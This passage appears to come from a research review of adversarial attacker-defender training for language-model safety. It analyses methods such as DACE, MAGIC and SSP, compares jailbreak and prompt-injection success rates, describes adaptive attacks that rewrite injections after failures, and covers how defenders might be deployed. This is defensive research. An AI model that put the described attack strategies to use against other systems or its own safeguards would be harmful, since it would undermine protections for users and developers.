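| Llama 3, 8 billion | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 3, 8 billion | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Replay helped on all four models, and using the UCB rule to choose what to replay generally helped more than replay itself. On Mistral, however, the rule made little difference overall and did slightly worse on three of the six attacks, so the paper's statement that the full method always has the lowest attack success rate is not quite right. One Vicuna entry is also uncertain, because the main results give 5.1 per cent and the ablation gives 10.1.

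In the same ablation, removing the model shared by attacker and defender gave the worst result on all four models tested, which goes against La Malfa and colleagues' case for separating the roles. With SSP, the Qwen model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 79.5 to 72.6, and the model refused 25.3 per cent of the safe requests on a test of over-refusal. Each of the four other defences in the comparison led to more refusals, but the paper gives no figure for the original model.

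### Rewarding attacks of different kinds

Replay only preserves what the attacker has already found. To make the attacker look further, Yu and colleagues divide attacks into a grid of 120 cells, with 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime and invasion of privacy, and 10 styles, such as role play, slang and misspelling. The attacker must name a cell before it writes each prompt. The coverage reward for a prompt *x* is

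max(0, [*H*(archive with *x*) − *H*(archive)] / largest possible increase in *H*).

*H* is the entropy of the archive, which is highest when every cell holds the same number of attacks. With three cells holding three, one and zero attacks, a prompt for the empty cell would earn the full reward of 1, a prompt for the cell with one attack would earn about 0.29, and a prompt for the fullest cell would earn nothing. Dividing by the largest possible increase in entropy keeps the reward from shrinking as the archive grows. A prompt that fails to beat the defender earns half as much.

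Earlier methods, including Active Attacks, reward novelty in the text or in numerical summaries of it. Yu and colleagues object that an attacker can satisfy such a reward by rewording the same trick. Their own reward could be exploited in a different way, by an attacker that names a rare cell but writes a common attack. To check for this, they had a separate classifier label 4,000 prompts at each of three points in training. Its labels matched the attacker's about 95 per cent of the time, and the agreement did not decline as training went on.

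They then compared DACE's attacker with MAGIC's on 600 harmful requests. The targets were four models that had not been used in either attacker's training, though one was the original version of the Qwen model that DACE's defender started from. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Attacker | Average success on the four models (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5 |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9 |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3 |
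| DACE, step 150 | 63.5 |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7 |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker had become worse than the untrained model, even against its own defender. It succeeded against that defender 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for the untrained attacker, so specialisation alone does not explain the decline.

Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse of MAGIC's attacker to a narrowing range of strategies. They report that its late attacks covered 46 per cent of the grid, while DACE's covered 88 per cent. But coverage counts a cell as full even if it contains only one attack. The entropy of the late attacks was almost the same for both, at 3.38 for MAGIC and 3.46 for DACE, which correspond to about 29 and 32 equally used cells. So DACE's late attacks were concentrated in its most-used strategies nearly as much as MAGIC's were. The archive was much broader, with an entropy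 equivalent to 74 cells. Something other than a lack of strategies, such as unstable training, probably contributed to the collapse of MAGIC's attacker.

DACE's attacker also helped against much stronger models. When used in AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated search for jailbreaks, it succeeded on 15.0 per cent of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.9 per cent of requests to GPT-5.5, compared with 6.9 and 10.0 per cent for the untrained model.

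Against DACE's own defender, the attacker trained with it succeeded 5.3 per cent of the time, while a model with no attack training succeeded 10.3 per cent of the time. The paper takes the low figure as evidence of a strong defence, but the gap also shows that the co-trained attacker was far from a best response. Success rates between models that trained together can therefore make the defender look safer than it is.

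### Separating replay from variety

DACE adds the grid, the coverage reward and replay all at once, but its appendix reports versions with some of them removed. Four versions use the grid and differ only in the other two components. These are their attack success rates on WildJailbreak, in per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| | No coverage reward | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 19.3 | 16.0 |
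| Replay | 15.0 | 6.8 |

Replay alone lowers the success rate by 4.3 points, and the coverage reward alone lowers it by 3.3. Together they lower it by 12.5 points, much more than the sum. A plausible reason is that replay is most useful when the archive contains many kinds of attack, and the defender benefits most from a varied attacker when it keeps training on earlier attacks.

In their summary of the ablation, Yu and colleagues attribute 2.0 points of the improvement over MAGIC to replay and 8.2 to the coverage reward. They acknowledge that this split depends on the order in which they added the components. Removing replay from the full system reduces the improvement by 9.2 points, slightly more than removing the coverage reward does.

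The full system answered 94.0 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 90.0 per cent without replay, and did better in open-ended conversation, so the improvement from replay did not come from refusing more. Extra training may explain part of the benefit, since replay increases the number of prompts in each defender update by half, although the paper describes the training budgets as matched.

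A second set of measurements links each component to the problem it was meant to solve. The researchers took 4,000 attacks from around each of three training steps and tested them against the final defender from the same run.

| Version | Grid cells filled at the end (%) | Success of attacks from step 100 (%) | From step 200 (%) | From step 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
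| No coverage reward | 35 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| No replay | 99 | 24.5 | 20.1 | 12.8 |

Without the coverage reward, successful attacks filled only about a third of the grid. Without replay, the attacker stayed varied, but the older an attack was, the better it worked on the final defender. Forgetting would produce this pattern, which disappears in the full system. Testing the attacks on defenders from the middle of the run would have strengthened the evidence, because it would have shown whether the defender had once resisted them.

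Each of these ablations was run only once. Three full runs of DACE gave success rates between 6.2 and 7.6 per cent, and three of MAGIC gave 18.1 to 21.2 per cent. The drop to 6.8 is therefore much larger than the variation between runs, but the smaller effects of 3 or 4 points are less certain.

The choice of judge is a bigger concern, because Qwen3Guard both supplied the training rewards and scored the ablations. When Yu and colleagues scored the finished defenders with other judges, the attack success rate against DACE on WildJailbreak rose from 6.8 to 25.7 per cent under both WildGuard and GPT-4o. The rate against MAGIC was 46.7 per cent under WildGuard and 26.2 per cent under GPT-4o. DACE's lead over MAGIC on this benchmark is 13 points with Qwen3Guard, 21 with WildGuard and half a point with GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues say the lead survives a change of judge, which is true on most of their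 benchmarks but not on this one. The ablations also use WildJailbreak, so another judge might shrink the differences between them too.

DACE still beat MAGIC, with GPT-4o as the judge, against attacks that search for weaknesses in the finished model, which are a better test. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PAIR's success rate was 25.3 per cent with MAGIC and 17.8 per cent with DACE, and AutoDAN-Turbo's was 54.7 and 42.8 per cent. Averaged over five automated attacks and the plain requests, DACE's improvement over MAGIC was 4.3 points on this model and 11.3 on Llama.

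Multi-turn attacks remain a serious weakness. X-Teaming, with ten plans for each harmful request, succeeded on 94.9 per cent of requests against the original Qwen model, 85.4 per cent against MAGIC and 79.1 per cent against DACE. Individual plans succeeded against DACE 37.5 per cent of the time. DACE's grid and archive contain only single prompts, so their breadth gives limited protection against an attack spread over a whole conversation.

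### How to weight what has been kept

These experiments support keeping a broad range of attacks and retraining on old ones, but they give almost no evidence about equilibrium weights. Ma and colleagues use a meta-solver but compare it only with training against a fixed opponent. Wallace and colleagues vary the set of defenders and compute no equilibrium. Yu and colleagues compare replay with no replay, but not with uniform replay. The SSP ablation comes closest to comparing two weightings, but both options are simple rules based on the current model.

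DACE and SSP keep only the current defender, so solving a game over their stored attacks would not be enough to fill this gap. With one defender, the payoff table has one column, and the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to always use the most successful attack. In the running example, training on only that attack restarts the cycle from D1 to D3 and back, whereas threat-based weights at least keep every attack in training. Equilibrium weights become more useful only when the table also includes old defenders, as when including D1, D2 and D3 led to D4.

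A fair test would therefore store defenders as well as attackers and repeat the same training with different meta-solvers (newest opponent only, uniform, threat-weighted and equilibrium). Each run would need the same compute and the same reward for helpful answers, and a new attacker would have to train against each final defender. Storage need not be an obstacle, since the adapters that La Malfa and colleagues trained contain at most 3.3 per cent of a model's parameters. Filling in the table of results for every attacker-defender pair would take more work. With 20 attackers, 20 defenders and 1,000 conversations per pair, a judge would have to score 400,000 conversations, and its consistent mistakes would distort the weights that the meta-solver computes from the table.

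## What is deployed, and how to measure what an attacker could still gain

A developer who ran double oracle to the end would still have to decide what to deploy, because the guarantee applies to the defender's whole mixture, not to the last model trained. In round 5 of the run on the three attacks and four defenders, the even mixture of D1, D2 and D3 holds every attack to 40 per cent, but A1 reaches 70 per cent against D3, the newest model, alone. In round 6 the newest model, D4, makes up the whole mixture, so deploying it alone loses nothing.

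### Three ways to deploy the result

The most literal option is to keep all the models in the mixture and draw one at random. This needs no further training, and it preserves the guarantee as long as attackers cannot tell which model they have drawn. Only one model runs per query, so answering takes little more compute than before, but the developer has to keep every model in memory and test each one. Users may also get noticeably different answers to the same question.

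The system can draw a model for each query or once per user. If it draws for each query, a new model may take over in the middle of a conversation and have to process all the earlier text again. Drawing once per user avoids this, but it gives an attacker time to find out which model is answering, and anyone can get another draw by opening a second account.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the mixture's answers. A perfect student would answer any given prompt unsafely as often as the mixture does when a model is drawn afresh for each query. Real students make errors, which are likely to be worst on prompts unlike those in the distillation data, and an attacker will look for such prompts. The student is therefore a new strategy that needs its own tests. Distillation also requires an extra training run and a large set of answers from every model in the mixture.

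The last option is to train one generalist on the attacker's mixture. The algorithm finds D4 this way, but the method does not always produce a safe defender. If D4 did not exist, each specialist would be a best response to the even mixture of attacks. The attacks would succeed against it 40 per cent of the time on average, but one of them would succeed 70 per cent of the time. A developer who trains a generalist has to check the success rate of every attack separately, because one attack can succeed far more often than the average.

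Wallace and colleagues document that OpenAI trains a generalist, though without equilibrium weights. They describe GPT-5.6 as a single production model trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, and earlier versions of that attacker contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2. They do not mention choosing randomly between models or distilling a mixture of them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, which makes other companies' choices harder to establish.

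### Three tries instead of one

Suppose an attacker has three independent tries and needs only one success. The table gives the attacker's chance of success, in per cent, when it uses those tries optimally. The last row is for the weaker generalist from the start of the report, against which every attack succeeds 45 per cent of the time.

| Deployed defender | One try | Three tries |
|---|---|---|
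| D1, D2 or D3, drawn afresh for each query | 40 | 78.4 |
| D1, D2 or D3, drawn once per user | 40 | 83.8 |
| D4 | 35 | 72.5 |
| Weaker generalist | 45 | 83.4 |

With a fresh draw for each try, every try fails with probability 0.6 whichever attack it uses, so the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4 per cent. For D4, the chance is 1 − 0.65³ = 72.5 per cent.

If one randomly drawn specialist answers all of a user's queries, the attacker should try A1, A2 and A3 once each. Against any specialist, one of these attacks succeeds 70 per cent of the time, another 40 per cent and the third 10 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 83.8 per cent. Repeating a single attack three times would succeed only 67.6 per cent of the time, because a third of users have the specialist that stops it 90 per cent of the time.

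The fixed draw is worse for the defender because the attacker learns from each failure. If A1 fails, D1 becomes the most likely model, and the chance that A2 works rises from 40 to 45 per cent. If A2 fails too, A3 has a 51 per cent chance of working. An attacker who could recognise the specialist beforehand, perhaps from its writing style, would use the matching attack every time and have a 97.3 per cent chance of succeeding within three tries.

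An equilibrium computed for a single try can therefore make the defender look much safer than it is. With ten tries, the fresh draw concedes 99.4 per cent and D4 concedes 98.7, so D4's five-point advantage on a single try has almost disappeared. The equilibrium can also lead the developer to choose the wrong defender. The mixture of specialists beats the weaker generalist by five points on a single try, but the generalist is slightly better over three tries if the developer draws once per user. This reversal cannot happen when tries are independent and each gets a fresh draw, because the mixture that concedes least on one try then concedes least on any number of tries.

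The remedy is to change the payoffs before solving the game. An attacker's pure strategy becomes a plan for all *k* tries, and its payoff against a given defender is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ),

where *p*ₜ is the success rate of the attack used on try *t*. Three attacks and three tries give only ten different plans, if order does not matter. Twenty attacks and ten tries give about 20 million, which is again the kind of table that double oracle was designed to avoid writing out.

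The payoffs should also include the attacker's losses from failed attempts. Suppose the developer permanently blocks an attacker with probability *b* after each failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of eventual success is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*). For D4 with *b* = 0.5, this is 52 per cent, whereas an attacker with no risk of being blocked would eventually succeed. Detecting and blocking attackers may therefore help more than a few extra points of robustness per attempt, provided that blocked attackers cannot simply open new accounts.

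### How much retries help against real models

Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection succeeds within ten attempts about half the time. This figure comes from developers' own reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rate fell slightly over that period.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent, depending on the model. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing the lowest rate would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 139 tries. The participants could see the full conversation, which a real attacker often cannot.

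*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failure. It tested prompt injections, mostly found on real websites, against seven AI agents on 1,024 browsing tasks. When an injection failed, a group of language models studied the agent's response and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4.0 per cent of tasks, and the adapted ones on 31 to 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant, at 31 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65 per cent. Those rates were lower, at 8 and 29 per cent, when the attacker needed to change something such as a file or a message, not just the agent's answer. GPT-5.6 was not tested.

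On 28 per cent of the tasks, the attacker eventually beat all seven agents. Choosing a different agent from this group would not have prevented those failures, though choosing one at random might have made a successful injection harder to find.

The product formula is only a rough guide to such results. GPT-5.5's rate of 0.49 per cent for the original injections would imply at most 27 per cent after 64 independent tries, but adaptive attacks reached 65 per cent. Sonnet 5's rate of 2.05 per cent would imply up to 73 per cent, compared with the 31 per cent observed. For X-Teaming against DACE, the formula gives a success rate of 99 per cent for ten plans, but the actual rate was 79 per cent, presumably because the model resisted some requests whatever the plan. Developers should therefore measure success over the whole series of attempts instead of calculating it from single tries.

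### Cross-tables, held-out attackers and new attackers

A cross-table tests saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender, with the same requests, judge and number of attempts in every cell. Wallace and colleagues used one to check for forgetting, and cross-tables can also reveal cycles. In the public competition, different companies' models ranked consistently. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

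But a cross-table covers only the strategies that training has found. In Yu and colleagues' cross-table for DACE, attackers succeeded 1.6 to 3.4 per cent of the time against defenders from the same round, and attackers from earlier rounds never succeeded more than 1.9 per cent of the time. AutoDAN-Turbo, which had no part in the training, succeeded on 42.8 per cent of requests against the finished 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the gap may come from the judge, since even plain requests drew harmful answers 12.2 per cent of the time in the tests with AutoDAN-Turbo.

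Held-out attackers such as AutoDAN-Turbo show whether a defence works against attackers it was not trained on, but they may be weaker than an attacker designed for that defender. The most demanding test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it. The new attacker's improvement over the best previously known attack estimates how much an attacker could still gain. In round 3 of the running example, this would be the 30 points that A3 adds. As with any learned attacker, the estimate is a lower bound. It also leaves out the defender's possible gain, which counts towards exploitability but does not affect the worst case.

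When estimating what an attacker could still gain, testers should freeze the whole system, including any filters around the model, because that is what attackers face. Chen and colleagues found that testing parts separately can mislead: in 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had recognised it as an attack when asked only to classify the page. Testers should train several attackers with different methods, choose the best one on one set of requests and report its success rate on another. If that rate is still rising when the compute runs out, the true worst case is probably higher.

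### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran this kind of test on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work and gave it a large amount of compute. They checked successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not just exploited flaws in the scoring.

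Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them:

- Three defences add or optimise instructions in the prompt. Attacks on each succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time.
- Three train the model on existing attacks. The success rates were 96 to 100 per cent, including 96 per cent for a defence that had reported 2 per cent on a fixed set of attacks.
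- Four use a separate filter. Attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time against one and over 90 per cent against the others.
- Two rely on a hidden check. One fell to 76 per cent of attacks without knowledge of how it worked and 95 per cent with it, and the other failed in every case.

The last of these, Data Sentinel, is the closest to a game-theoretic defence. Its developers trained its detector with a minimax objective, which prepares it for the worst attack that the training procedure can find. A different search found attacks that the procedure had missed, so a minimax objective does not by itself guarantee performance against the worst possible attack.

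On a selected subset of the tests, the human participants as a group succeeded every time, while the automated evolutionary search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the humans, since one success from anyone in the group was enough, but it shows that an automated search can fail where a working attack exists. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately ignored the attacker's costs, so their results show that these defences can be broken but don't measure how often ordinary attackers would break them.

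### A published table with one attacker

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, built an arena in which any attacker can face any defence around a shared target model. They planted invented secrets in the target so the judge could tell a real leak from a made-up one. When a defence blocks an attack, the arena still records how the target would have answered, which separates the strength of the attack from the effect of the defence.

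Shen and colleagues' table covers four defences: a three-stage filter and a minimal one-question filter, each run by a large or a small model. It gives attack success rates in per cent over runs of thirty rounds, with three runs for each GPT-4o figure. The arena did not record which model was the target, so they worked this out afterwards from request logs, with less certainty for the two middle columns.

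| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage filter, large model | 0 | 3.3 | – | 0 |
| Three-stage filter, small model | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Minimal filter, large model | 4.4 | 0 | – | 63.3 |
| Minimal filter, small model | 13.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 70.0 |

The outcome often depended more on the target than on the defence. In one thirty-round run, the minimal filter blocked no attacks, but none succeeded because the target refused every time.

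All these figures come from one attacker, so in game terms the table has a single row. That is not enough to identify a cycle or tell whether mixing defences would help, and the defences might rank differently against another attacker. In the running example, D1 would look best in a table with only A1's row, because A1 succeeds against it just 10 per cent of the time, but A2 succeeds against it 70 per cent of the time. ACEA's attacker can use text hints about earlier rounds, but its weights stay fixed, so the table does not estimate what an attacker trained against each defence could achieve. In a separate run, an attacker, apparently another team's, succeeded in 23 of 26 rounds against the minimal filter on a permissive target. That is a higher rate than any in the table, but it comes from only one run.

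The observed success rates of zero also do not rule out successful attacks. If rounds are independent, no successes in 30 rounds is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once 71 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues report that three runs of the same pairing gave success rates of 20, 0 and 20 per cent.

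### What a claim of "near equilibrium" should report

A plateau in training or a low success rate on a benchmark is not enough to support such a claim. It should come with at least this information:

- The attacker's budget, including training compute, queries to the defender, human effort and access to the model's weights or filters. A curve of success against compute is more informative than one final figure.
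- The strategy space that the attacker could search. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, recorded no successes in 140 attacks on two models during browser tasks, but attacks on the same models in coding tasks succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time.
- The judge's error rate on answers produced by the new attacker, checked by people or a different method. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, a language-model judge counted 19.6 per cent of attacks as successful and a rule-based check counted 15.4 per cent.
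- Over-refusal in the same system, with the same settings. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model at detecting injections, also flagged 14 to 15 per cent of clean pages.
- The number of attempts allowed, what the attacker learns from each failure, and whether the defender makes a new random draw between attempts. Saban's zero in 140 is compatible with a rate of up to 2.6 per cent per attempt, or 23 per cent over ten independent attempts.
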